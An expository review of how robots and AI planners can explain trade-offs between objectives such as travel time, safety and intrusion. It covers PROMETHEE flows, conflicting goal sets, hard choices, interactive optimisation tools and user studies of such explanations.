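The required shift in weight is useful because people can compare it with the likely error in the weights. Moving 0.036 from time to safety changes both weights by that amount, a total change of about 0.07. In Flanigan and Si's first simulation, the average total error after forced answers was at least 0.28. The comparison is rough because their simulated people had five priorities and the robot has three objectives. Still, if the robot's designers learned its weights from forced answers, they should not be confident that C is the route people want.

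The required shift also depends on how designers set up the scales. The earlier rescaling, which stretched each objective to run from 0 to 10 in the second building and adjusted the weights to preserve the trade-offs, raises the required shift from 0.036 to 0.042 but leaves the ratio at 0.84. However, the ratio can hide a conflict when designers combine objectives. Suppose C's loss of 2.4 points for safety consists of a loss of 3.4 for collisions with people and a gain of 1.0 for collisions with furniture. If the robot counts these separately, the totals become 4.2 and 3.7 and the ratio rises to 0.88, although the margin is still 0.5.

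Adding up the reasons on each side also assumes that they don't affect each other. Corrente and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a car who gives less weight to speed if the faster car is also the uglier one. They use a more complicated formula in which a reason on one side can weaken a reason on the other.

Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding*, report conflict in words instead of a number. They define several perspectives, each with its own central weights, and vary those weights by, say, 15 percent. In their example, a dean compares students by grades. One student has 80 in mathematics, 90 in physics, 50 in literature and 70 in philosophy, and another has 70, 80, 80 and 70. If all subjects count equally, the second student is better for all weights within the 15 percent range. If the sciences count four times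 as much as the humanities, the first student is always better. If they count one and a half times as much, the result depends on the exact weights.

Greco and Słowiński classify the statement that the first student is at least as good as the second as "fully contradictory", because it is true from one perspective, false from another and unknown from the third. It would be "unknown" if small changes in the weights could reverse the result from every perspective. A dean who hears "unknown" could try to determine the weights more precisely, but one who hears "fully contradictory" would have to decide how much the sciences should matter. Greco and Słowiński use seven labels, which may be more than most users want, and suggest merging them into three or four when less detail is enough.

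### What a net flow hides

Decision analysts have long had a family of ranking methods, called PROMETHEE, that keeps the two sides apart for part of the calculation. The methods compare every pair of options on every criterion, using two thresholds. A difference up to the indifference threshold, *q*, counts as no preference, and a difference of at least the preference threshold, *p*, counts as a full preference of 1. In the version that Corrente and colleagues present, a difference *d* between the two gives a partial preference:

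(d − q) / (p − q)

The weighted sum of these preferences over all criteria gives π(a, b), the degree to which option *a* is preferred to option *b*. The degree to which *b* is preferred to *a*, π(b, a), is calculated separately, and both can be large. With *q* at 2 and *p* at 8, both degrees are 0 for the small tie, which indicates indifference, and 0.4 for the large tie, which indicates conflict.

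An option's positive flow is the average degree to which it is preferred to the others, and its negative flow is the average degree to which the others are preferred to it. The net flow is the positive flow minus the negative one. Suppose a fifth building has three routes, and the robot uses the same thresholds and its usual weights:

| Route | Time | Safety | Non-intrusion | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
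|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

PROMETHEE II ranks options by net flow, which ties all three routes. PROMETHEE I uses the positive and negative flows separately and ranks one option above another only if neither flow contradicts that ranking. R has a higher positive flow than S but also a higher negative flow, so the two are incomparable under PROMETHEE I. From this result, the user can see that R has greater strengths and greater weaknesses than S, which the net flow doesn't show.

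In *PROMETHEE Methods*, Brans and Mareschal call the complete ranking more disputable because taking the difference between positive and negative flows loses information, so they recommend looking at both the partial and complete rankings. They also think any good method should show how the criteria conflict. Theirs does this with a diagram in which criteria that favour different options point in opposite directions. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) applies PROMETHEE II to group decisions and notes that each weight's effect is fairly easy to interpret because net flows are weighted sums.

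But the flows don't reliably show how strongly two particular options conflict. One of R and T is as fast and dangerous as possible and the other is as slow and safe as possible, yet PROMETHEE I classifies them as indifferent because their flows are equal. The flows are averages over all the other routes, so they lose the information that π(R, T) and π(T, R) are both 0.4. With only two options, PROMETHEE I can never classify them as incomparable, since the positive flow of one is the negative flow of the other. Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) also find shortcomings in how PROMETHEE I identifies incomparable options, and they propose a replacement that compares weighted groups of criteria. They note that methods of this general type leave options unranked either because the information strongly conflicts or because there isn't enough of it. A robot would need to tell its user which of these applies.

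### Goals that cannot all be met

So far, conflict has been a matter of degree, but some goals, such as delivering a package today, are either met or not. A robot may have too little battery to deliver every package. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built a planning tool for such problems that needs no weights. They assume that people find it hard to state their preferences as numbers and would rather explore what is possible.

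The tool works out all the minimal unsolvable goal subsets. Each is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists that achieves the rest if any one of them is dropped. Suppose the robot has 27 minutes before it needs to recharge. Delivering to the lab takes 12 minutes, to the library 10 and to the workshop 8, and avoiding the private offices adds 6 minutes to the trip. There are two minimal unsolvable subsets:

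- lab, library and workshop (30 minutes)
- lab, library and avoiding the offices (28 minutes)

Asking for all four is impossible too, but that set is not minimal because it contains both of the others.

If the current plan delivers to the lab and the library, a user may ask why the robot doesn't avoid the private offices. The robot can answer that avoiding them would mean giving up the lab or the library. It gives the same answer if the user asks about the workshop. The user can now see that the lab and the library together cause every conflict, and that dropping either would allow the robot to do everything else. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, describe such discoveries as one purpose of the method. People may reconsider a goal that seemed important once they learn how many others it excludes.

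Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks with limited fuel and five packages. One of its minimal unsolvable subsets contains two goals: keeping the red truck off the road between a café and a packing station, and using one truck for two particular packages. Someone who asks why the red truck takes that road learns that avoiding it would mean splitting the two packages between trucks, which few people would guess from the map.

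Eifler and colleagues distinguish two cases in which a question has no answer of this form, with examples about a parent who has to fit shopping, sports and music lessons into one afternoon. In the first, the goal is compatible with everything the user has insisted on, and the planner left it out only because nobody asked for it. The tool then shows that the parent can take a friend to the sports centre as well. In the second, the user has insisted on goals that no plan can achieve together, and the tool lists the minimal sets of conflicting goals.

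These answers are harder to manipulate than a comparison with a single alternative, because "you would have to give up the lab or the library" is true of every possible plan that avoids the offices. However, the method has to reason about all plans, and the number of conflicts can grow quickly. One of Eifler and colleagues' test problems, about a rover on Mars, has 14 goals but more than 80 minimal unsolvable subsets, so the tool shows only those that are relevant to the user's question. In a user study, people who could ask such questions tended to find better combinations of goals.

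The robot's answer does not show how close the goals are to being compatible. With one more minute of battery, the robot could deliver to the lab and the library and still avoid the offices. A user who knew that might ask for a slightly larger battery or let the robot pass one office. The subsets also don't rank the goals by importance. When goals can be met to different degrees, Sukkerd and colleagues' comparisons in minutes and collisions are more informative.

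### Options that may be incomparable

Some philosophers hold that strong conflict can leave two options incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls such cases hard choices and argues that current AI agents cannot recognise them. In Jean-Paul Sartre's classic example, a student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother, and neither option seems better to him.

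The small improvement test shows why such a case is not a tie. If the two options were equally good, slightly improving one would make it the better choice. But if the student learned that he could contribute a little more to the war, he would presumably still be torn. According to Wang, most philosophers in this field think that no amount of further information would remove the difficulty. A minority believe that one option is better or that the two are equal, and that the student just doesn't know which.

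A weighted sum fails this test. In the large tie between the two routes, improving either route's safety by 0.1 points raises its overall score by 0.04, so the robot would prefer the improved route. Wang argues that an agent that maximises one score has a complete ranking by construction, whereas hard choices violate completeness. Listing the Pareto-optimal options doesn't identify hard choices either, because two options can both be Pareto-optimal when they are equally good or when one is obviously better, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake. Nor is it enough that a program gives each of two actions a probability of 50 percent, since this could reflect uncertainty about the facts or a judgement that the actions are equally good.

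Wang also sees a problem for systems that learn from people's choices, because a choice doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. Flanigan and Si's simulations give some idea of how much this can distort the learned weights.

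Wang proposes detecting hard choices by giving an agent several reward models whose weights differ slightly, each representing one acceptable way to balance the objectives. The agent has a preference only if all the models rank the options the same way; if they don't, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members rank them differently.

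Suppose that in the second building, one model gives time a weight of 0.36 and safety a weight of 0.44, and another swaps these weights. The first model scores D 0.06 points above C, and the second scores C 1.06 points above D, so the choice between them is hard. It stays hard if C's safety improves by 0.1 points, because the first model still scores D higher. The proposal therefore passes the small improvement test in this case.

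The two models also rank the routes in the small tie differently, each by a tiny margin, so the agent would classify that choice as hard too. But if the less safe route becomes 0.1 points safer, it is as safe as the other route and still slightly quicker, so both models rank it higher. In the large tie, the models still rank the routes differently after the same improvement. An agent could distinguish the two ties by checking whether the rankings still differ after a small improvement, provided that someone has decided what counts as small.

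Wang offers the proposal as a concept and did not test it. Its results depend on the range of weights that the designers consider acceptable. If the range is very wide, almost every choice between Pareto-optimal options will be hard, and if it is very narrow, almost none will. The models would also disagree in the same way if the designers believed that one set of weights was correct but didn't know which. Wang insists on distinguishing this uncertainty from a case where several sets are acceptable, because more research could resolve only the uncertainty. The agent's calculations don't include this distinction, so an explanation could convey it only if the designers recorded why they chose the range.

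### The system still has to act

A robot at a junction must soon choose a route, and defenders of a single score can add that its weights already determine which one. If those weights are right, C is better by 0.5 points, however strong the reasons against it, and telling users about the conflict might lead them to doubt a correct decision. PROMETHEE II can always produce a complete ranking by subtracting one flow from the other, and Brans and Mareschal report that decision-makers often ask for one.

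Critics of optimisation mostly accept that a system still has to act when a choice is hard. Wang acknowledges that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. An agent that recognises a choice as hard can still pick at random or fall back on a weighted sum. Brans and Mareschal want as few incomparable pairs of options as is realistic, because otherwise most pairs would be incomparable and the method would be of little use.

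But even when the robot has to act, it can take route C and also record that the reasons for and against came to 3.2 and 2.7, which takes almost no extra computation. The argument that the weights are correct doesn't justify leaving this out, because the conflict indicates how much the choice depends on their being correct. An error in the weights would be harmless when choosing between A and B, but a small one could make C the wrong choice. A more serious problem is that users would probably start to ignore the reports if the robot reported a conflict on every trip, so designers would need a threshold such as Flanigan and Si's.

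How the robot breaks a tie also affects what it can truthfully tell people. If it finds a choice hard and picks at random, the honest explanation is that it had strong reasons on both sides and picked at random. Citing the time saved would give a reason that did not decide the choice. Wang adds that random picking weakens the connection between an agent's internal states and its actions, which would be a drawback if people wanted to hold such agents accountable.

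Wang considers two alternatives to picking at random. The first is to let a human decide, which works when choices are infrequent and there is time. The second is for the agent to reconsider its own priorities until it has a preference, as a person might. According to Wang, no current technology can do this the way humans do. An agent that could change its own objectives might adopt ones that people don't want. Its choices would also become harder to explain, because the weights that produced one choice might no longer exist by the next.

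For autonomous vehicles, many of these decisions can be made before the car is on the road. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose that developers simulate situations in which a vehicle cannot satisfy all the relevant values, and show them to the people affected. For example, a vehicle might pass cyclists at a legal distance that still frightens them. The developers would use people's reactions to rank the values and set the conditions under which the vehicle may rely on that ranking. Outside those conditions, the vehicle would hand the decision to a person or another authority. Rakow and colleagues also want vehicles to log the goals and beliefs involved in a conflict, so that when someone complains about a manoeuvre, developers can find out which values conflicted and revise the ranking if necessary.

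## Showing the range of compromises and letting people choose

Rakow and colleagues want developers to show people possible conflicts before a vehicle is on the road. Some researchers go further and would show people the results of each possible weighting and let them choose one, so the system does not have to justify a weighting of its own.

In the fourth building, the robot took route G because it counted one expected collision as 18 minutes of travel. Instead of justifying this figure, it could show the user which route each figure would lead to:

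| Value of avoiding one collision | Best route | Travel time (minutes) | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.6 minutes | K | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 to 12.4 minutes | J | 10 | 0.6 |
| 12.4 to 16 minutes | H | 14.8 | 0.2125 |
| 16 to 20 minutes | G | 15 | 0.2 |
| More than 20 minutes | L | 17 | 0.1 |

Each boundary is the rate at which two neighbouring routes have the same total cost. A user can pick J because ten minutes and 0.6 collisions seem acceptable, without having thought about what a collision is worth. The choice also gives the robot a range for that user's rate, which it can use on later trips.

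The main argument for this approach is that people often don't know what they want until they see the available options. *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2022) warns that preferences stated in advance can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A user who asks for a 9-minute trip with 0.1 expected collisions wants a route that doesn't exist. One who settles for 17 minutes and 0.6 expected collisions could save seven minutes by taking J, which is just as safe.

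Weights that were right at first can also go out of date. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it has little. Hayes and colleagues point out that a system that has learned several policies can adapt quickly when preferences change, while one trained on a single combined reward has learned only one compromise.

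### Stating targets instead of weights

R-XIMO, a method by Misitano and colleagues, helps people who explore the range of compromises step by step. The person states a target for each objective, and an optimisation program returns a Pareto-optimal solution close to those targets. The person looks at the result, changes the targets and tries again.

One of the formulas they use resembles the Chebyshev formula, with the person's targets in place of the ideal point. For each objective, it calculates

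(value − target) / (worst value − best value)

where the worst and best values are those on the Pareto front. It then picks the option whose largest result is smallest. (A small extra term rules out options that another option matches or beats.)

In the fourth building, travel times range from 9 to 17 minutes and expected collisions from 0.1 to 2.2. If the user asks for 10 minutes and 0.2 collisions, the program returns route J. J meets the time target and misses the collision target by 0.4, which is 0.4 / 2.1 = 0.19 of the range. G misses the time target by five minutes, which is 5 / 8 = 0.63 of the range, and the other routes also do worse than J. If the user asks for 0.1 collisions but still wants to arrive in 10 minutes, the program still returns J. It returns G only if the user also relaxes the time target, say to 15 minutes.

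It is easy to guess which target keeps an objective from improving when there are two objectives, but it can be hard with five. R-XIMO identifies the target using SHAP values, which are based on the Shapley value. It replaces some of the person's targets with other values, finds the new solution, and averages how much each target changed the result for each objective. These averages form a square table. If lower numbers are better, a positive entry means that a target made an objective worse.

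Suppose that replacement targets lead to an average trip of 12 minutes, but this user's targets lead to a trip of 14. The row for travel time might contain −2 for the time target, +3 for the collision target and +1 for the intrusion target, which add up to the two extra minutes. If the user wants a quicker trip, R-XIMO picks the objective with the largest positive number in this row as the rival, which here is collisions. It then suggests asking for a shorter time and relaxing the collision target. When an objective's own target has the worst effect on it, R-XIMO picks the objective whose target has the next worst effect.

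One of the researchers demonstrated R-XIMO on a hypothetical river that a fishery and a city pollute. The five objectives included water quality in the city and downstream, the fishery's return on investment and an additional city tax. The researcher first asked for the best possible value of every objective, and then wanted cleaner water in the city. R-XIMO suggested accepting a lower return for the fishery. After the researcher relaxed all the targets, especially the fishery's return, the oxygen level in the city rose from 5.75 to 6.00 and the return fell from 6.91 to 6.26 percent. For cleaner water downstream, R-XIMO suggested a higher tax. The researcher was satisfied after six rounds.

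Misitano and colleagues also tested the suggestions on 1,000 random sets of targets for the river. Using the formula above, they tightened the target for one objective and relaxed its rival's, each by 20 percent of the range. The objective with the tighter target improved in 86.5 percent of cases, and the median change was an improvement of about 14 percent. Tightening the target alone worked almost as often, in 81.5 percent of cases, but the median improvement was only about 5 percent. With another formula, the suggestions were less reliable, and the objective got worse in 31 percent of cases.

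The only outside user was a forestry expert, who balanced timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat in a Finnish forest. When the expert wondered how to raise income, R-XIMO suggested storing less carbon. The expert didn't want that and asked for more stored carbon instead. In this small example, learning what higher income would require giving up changed what the expert wanted, as advocates of this approach expect.

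The expert liked the suggestions and thought they saved some rounds, but found the explanations too long and didn't read them. The expert also said it was not always clear why R-XIMO had picked one objective over another, which the explanations were meant to show.

### Reducing hundreds of plans to a few decisions

A list of five routes is easy to read, but a larger building could have hundreds of Pareto-optimal plans. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to summarise them. Its main example is a robot with the same three objectives as the delivery robot, on a map with 69 locations.

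They first ran the planner with many different weights, which gave them 215 plans. For each plan they recorded the weights, the expected results and the action at every point where the robot had a choice. They then used statistical methods to find the variables that best distinguish the plans and to group similar plans together. The result was four strategies:

- collision-avoidant (34.9 percent of the plans)
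- intrusiveness-avoidant (34.4 percent)
- fast (17.7 percent)
- balanced (13 percent)

A few locations accounted for much of the difference between the plans. At one of them, collision-avoidant plans usually continued to a private location and intrusiveness-avoidant plans to a public one, while fast and balanced plans often didn't go there. Wohlrab and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights, to predict what the robot would do at this location. For example, with weights of 0.4 for time and 0.3 for each of the other objectives, the robot would go through the private location. Someone who objects to that can use the tree to see which weights to change.

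Their second example shows how such a summary could prevent unnecessary debate. A fleet of drones has to find targets without being shot down, and flying lower makes both detecting targets and being shot down more likely. At an important point in the mission, the fleet descends by two levels if the weight on survival is below 0.82, keeps its altitude if the weight is between 0.82 and 0.91, and climbs if it is higher. Two people who disagree about whether survival deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 therefore don't need to settle the question for this decision, because the fleet would descend by two levels either way.

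The summaries lose information. In the analysis of the plans' actions, the two main dimensions captured 78 percent of the variation for the robot but only 56 percent for the drones. The method also misses compromises in concave parts of the Pareto front, because a weighted sum never selects them. Wohlrab and colleagues tested whether the method could be applied to both systems and how much it simplified the information, but not whether people found the charts usable.

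### Setting priorities with the consequences in view

A later study did involve users. Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, in *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (2024), built a dashboard called OBJUST for people who supervise robots. Users compare the objectives in pairs with sliders, and the software turns their answers into weights. A map then shows the best route for those weights next to the best route for each objective alone. A table lists how each route performs on time, safety and privacy, and a short text explains the result.

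The text can correct the natural assumption that weights are a ranking. In one example, travel time had the highest weight, but the robot chose a route that was better for safety and privacy. The text explained that the routes differed more in safety and privacy than in time. Without this explanation, users who expected the most important objective to decide the route might conclude that the robot had ignored the weights.

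The researchers first asked seven people to work out by hand which route would be best for given weights. Nobody could satisfactorily explain why a route was best unless only one objective counted. Four of these people and three new participants then tried the dashboard on maps with 6 and 37 locations. Their explanations improved after each task, and all seven strongly agreed that the dashboard let them accomplish their tasks. They all named the table of costs as a favourite feature.

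Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson call this a pilot study. It had few participants, all with a background in technology or design. Its other main weakness is that it compared the dashboard only with calculating routes by hand, which almost any tool would improve on. The study suggests that people find it hard to predict the effects of weights and like to see them. It did not test whether people end up with weights that suit them better.

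### Comparing learned policies by results and behaviour

Results alone may not be enough to choose between policies. Two delivery policies could both average 12 minutes and 0.3 collisions, even though one drives slowly through a crowded lobby and the other races down an empty corridor. According to *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), *Navigating Trade-Offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) therefore summarises a set of learned policies by both their results and their behaviour. To summarise behaviour, it uses HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that picks out important moments and shows what the system did just before and after them. Users can then compare how policies act around those moments as well as what they achieve.

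Rajapakse and colleagues object that such summaries don't explain which behaviour produces a given compromise. Their own method, TREX, tries to find out by removing one kind of behaviour at a time:

1. Run the trained system at several weightings and record what it does. They used weights of 0.25 and 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25, with 25 runs for each pair.
2. Cut the recordings into short, overlapping segments of 20 steps, and convert each segment into a list of numbers that represents it.
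3. Group similar segments into clusters, separately for each weighting.
4. Train a new policy to imitate all the recordings for a weighting. Then train further policies in the same way, each with one cluster left out.
5. Compare the results of these policies on each objective.

If R is the total reward for an objective, the relative change from leaving out a cluster is

ΔR = (R with all clusters − R without the cluster) / R with all clusters

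A positive ΔR means the policy did worse on this objective without the cluster, so the cluster's behaviour presumably helped. A negative ΔR means the behaviour hurt the policy's performance on the objective.

One of the test systems was a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, that tries to run fast and save energy. With equal weights, TREX found three clusters:

| Training data | Speed reward | Energy-saving reward |
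|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

Rajapakse and colleagues watched typical segments and saw the robot take short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two clusters. The explanation for a user would be that the robot saves energy by hopping and would run faster without the hops. This assumes that the retrained policies represent the original system. Cluster 1 is harder to explain because it also contains long strides, yet the robot ran faster without it. Its strides may be slower than those in cluster 2, but a user who saw only the video clips would have misjudged the cluster's effect on speed.

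TREX also scores each cluster by how much it shifts the balance between the two objectives. The printed formula mistakenly uses the first objective's change on both sides of a subtraction. The published scores for HalfCheetah fit |ΔR₁ − ΔR₂|, where ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the changes in the two objectives, which gives cluster 0 a score of 0.34 + 0.15, or about 0.49. Most of the scores for the other two robots fit a weighted version, |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Scores for different robots are therefore not comparable.

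The two changes are more informative than the score when they have the same sign. Another robot, Ant, had to travel both east and north. At equal weights, leaving out one cluster reduced the two rewards by 14 and 13 percent, so its score was close to zero. The clips showed the robot moving diagonally, which helps with both objectives. This makes it less likely that the rewards fell because the remaining data was too poor to learn from. A user could learn from this that the objectives do not always conflict.

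TREX does not always find a decisive behaviour. When speed had a weight of 0.75, HalfCheetah's movements fell into six clusters, and leaving out any one of them changed each reward by at most 5 percent. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs a new policy for every cluster at every weighting, which meant 15 policies to explain three compromises for HalfCheetah.

### When nobody can be asked

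A car that has to brake can't wait for six rounds of R-XIMO, so people have to choose a compromise beforehand in such cases. HalfCheetah's original policy takes the weights as an input, so a system like it can switch compromises immediately, but it still needs a signal to switch. For example, the owner of a delivery robot could set it to favour speed while its battery is more than half full and save energy after that.

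A rule that fixes the weights in advance is better if the owner has seen what those weights lead to, but it doesn't help in situations that nobody considered. It also doesn't explain individual choices. A pedestrian who asks why the robot cut across their path learns little from a chart of all the compromises its owner could have chosen. They need to know what the robot gained by cutting across.

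### Too many compromises to show

The number of possible compromises grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Many of them would lead to the same plan, but a planner has to work out which ones do, and a screen can't show a ten-dimensional Pareto front. Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson expect that a dashboard for many objectives would have to hide some information to avoid overwhelming its users. Rosero's 2025 research plan, *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, lists both large numbers of objectives and changing preferences as open problems.

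Whoever decides which options to hide also influences the choice, just as a designer can make the robot's route look better by comparing it with a bad alternative. Suppose the robot in the fourth building shows only three routes. If it shows G, J and K, J is the middle option. If it shows L, G and J, G is the middle option and J is the most dangerous. Someone who tends to pick the middle option would choose J in the first case and G in the second, even though their priorities and the routes themselves are the same.

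Labels and percentages can have a similar effect. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues named their four strategies by hand, and "balanced" sounds more reasonable than "intrusiveness-avoidant". In the drone example, 81.5 percent of the plans belonged to the strategy they called "risk-taker". This percentage mainly reflects how many of the sampled weights led to such plans, but a user might take it as a sign that most people would accept the risk.

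The starting point also matters, because people who explore options step by step may stay close to the first solution they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Misitano and colleagues hope that R-XIMO's suggestions can help people avoid this, but acknowledge that their work doesn't show that they do. The suggestions also steer people, because R-XIMO names only one objective to give up when there may be several. The forestry expert rejected one of these suggestions, but someone who knew less about forests might have followed it. Showing the two or three most effective sacrifices would leave more of the decision to the user, and R-XIMO already calculates the numbers needed.

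Designers also decide who gets to choose. If the person waiting for the package sets the sliders, they benefit from a fast route through the private offices, while the people working there put up with the intrusion. The building's manager could first agree with the people in the offices on a limit for intrusion, and the robot could then offer recipients only the compromises within that limit.

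## Whether trade-off explanations help people judge a choice

An accurate explanation of what a robot gave up may still not help people judge its choice, so researchers have to test such explanations on people. A handful of controlled experiments have done this, but their tasks vary widely, from checking a delivery route to guessing a program's next move in a game.

### Spotting a robot with the wrong priorities

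The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues comes closest to the situation of someone using a delivery robot. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each a price list for travel time, collisions and intrusion to treat as their own priorities. Each participant saw three building maps, each showing a route the robot proposed, and judged whether it was the best available route by those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with the same prices, so its route was the best. In the other half, it had planned with different, randomly drawn priorities, and a better route existed.

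All participants saw the proposed route on the map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. About half, chosen at random, also received contrastive explanations, which compared the route with one to three alternatives and gave the robot's judgment of each. To check that participants understood the task, Sukkerd and colleagues asked them to work out the total cost of each proposed route and included an easy scenario. The researchers excluded seven people who gave unreasonable answers. The remaining 49 participants without explanations and 50 with them gave 297 answers in total.

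The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is a much stronger claim. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Someone who is right 68 percent of the time cannot become 3.8 times more likely to be right, because that would be a probability of 258 percent.

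The published coefficients make it possible to convert the odds into probabilities. The fitted model is

ln(odds of a correct answer) = 0.75 + 1.34 × E − 1.01 × M

where E is 1 if the person received explanations and M is 1 if the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Otherwise they are 0. For someone without explanations whose robot shares their priorities, the logarithm of the odds is 0.75, so the odds are about 2.1 to 1 and the probability is 2.1 / 3.1, or about 68 percent. The other three cases work the same way:

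| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

These figures are for a typical person and a typical question, because the model also adjusts for differences in people's skill and in how hard the questions were. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.3 when the priorities matched and 1.7 when they didn't.

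The bottom row matters more, because a user who misses a mismatch lets the robot go on doing the wrong thing. Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance in that row, so they probably tended to accept whatever the robot proposed. The model's estimate of their confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether or not the robot shared their priorities.

Explanations raised people's confidence by 0.42 points, but this is an improvement only if their answers are correct. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore also combined confidence and correctness into a score from −4 to +4, counting confidence as positive if the answer was correct and negative if it was wrong. Explanations raised the average score by 1.72 points, though people who had them still missed about one mismatch in four.

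Much of the benefit may come from letting participants compare routes with simple arithmetic. Suppose a participant's prices make one collision as bad as ten minutes of travel, and the robot in the fourth building proposes route G, with 15 minutes and 0.2 expected collisions. That is equivalent to 17 minutes. Without an explanation, the participant would have to find other routes on the map and estimate their collisions. An explanation tells them about route J, with 10 minutes and 0.6 expected collisions. They can work out that this is equivalent to 16 minutes and conclude that the robot chose wrongly. Participants could use a calculator and had already passed a test on applying a price list. No group saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons for rejecting them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the alternatives from the effect of the reasons. Most of the benefit probably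 came from the alternatives, since the robot's reasons add nothing to this calculation.

With yes-or-no answers, the experiment also scores all mistakes as equally bad. A participant who counted a collision as 14 minutes would do best with route H, but the robot would mention only J and L, which are both worse than G for that participant. The participant would wrongly approve G and lose the equivalent of about 1.5 seconds, whereas missing J in the earlier example would lose a full minute.

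### Finding a better plan

Eifler and colleagues tested explanations of conflicts between goals by asking participants to improve a plan instead of judging one. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose which goals to insist on, looked at the plan the software produced, and tried again with a different selection. In each of three planning problems, 20 people could ask why the plan left out a goal and learn what they would have to give up for it, while 20 others could not ask. Everyone received £5 and could earn up to £2.50 more, depending on their points.

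The results differed between the problems. People who could ask questions had the clearest advantage when planning a parent's afternoon of shopping, sports and music lessons. When planning package deliveries with limited fuel, they were ahead only after about 12 minutes. That problem may have been too easy, since people without explanations got 60 percent of the points within six minutes. When planning data collection by a Mars rover, the group with explanations was ahead for the first 21 minutes, but after half an hour both groups had reached only about 80 percent. Eifler and colleagues suspect this problem was too hard for people with so little time.

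They also invited participants back for the later problems and kept them in the same group. For the Mars rover problem, ten participants in the group without explanations and seven in the group with them had taken part before. Returning participants did better than newcomers in both groups, and the explanations helped them more. This may be because they had practised with the tool, or because people who were good at such puzzles were more willing to return. Seven people is also a very small sample.

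A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped 11 people from the explanation group for never asking a question, nine of them in the delivery problem. They dropped only two from the comparison group, for not doing the task properly. People who never asked a question may have been less motivated, and equally unmotivated people would have stayed in the comparison group, which had no help function. This could make the explanations look more useful than they were. The comparison estimates how well people do when they use the explanations, but a designer may also want to know how well they do when the explanations are merely available.

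Within the explanation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.3 in each problem. With 20 people per problem, that could easily be chance. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) examined the same relationship with 131 people and a harder version of the parent's afternoon. One group picked questions from a menu and got answers from fixed templates. The other could also type questions freely, and a language model (GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old) worded the answers.

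The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, but the language model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. In that group, people who asked more questions scored higher (correlation 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on each other. Persistent people may instead both ask more questions and plan better, although that would not explain why the template group was different. The study had no group without explanations because Eifler and colleagues had already tested one, so it gives no new evidence that either kind of explanation helps.

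Eifler and colleagues also asked the people who got no explanations what they would have liked to know. Seven wanted to know which goals conflicted, which is what the method assumes people want to know. But 13 asked about the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could pick up a package that another had dropped off. Newcomers may need to learn what is possible before they learn about trade-offs.

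### Describing a program and predicting its moves

Anderson and colleagues studied reward bars, which divide a program's expected reward by objective. In two-hour laboratory sessions at Oregon State University, 124 people without AI training watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants guessed each move before seeing it. After each guess, one group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (pictures of which parts of the game most affected the program's estimates), a third saw both, and a control group saw only the move and its result. At the end, all participants described in their own words how the program made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

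People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 200 tries). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). But that comparison includes people who saw both kinds, so it doesn't show that bars alone are enough.

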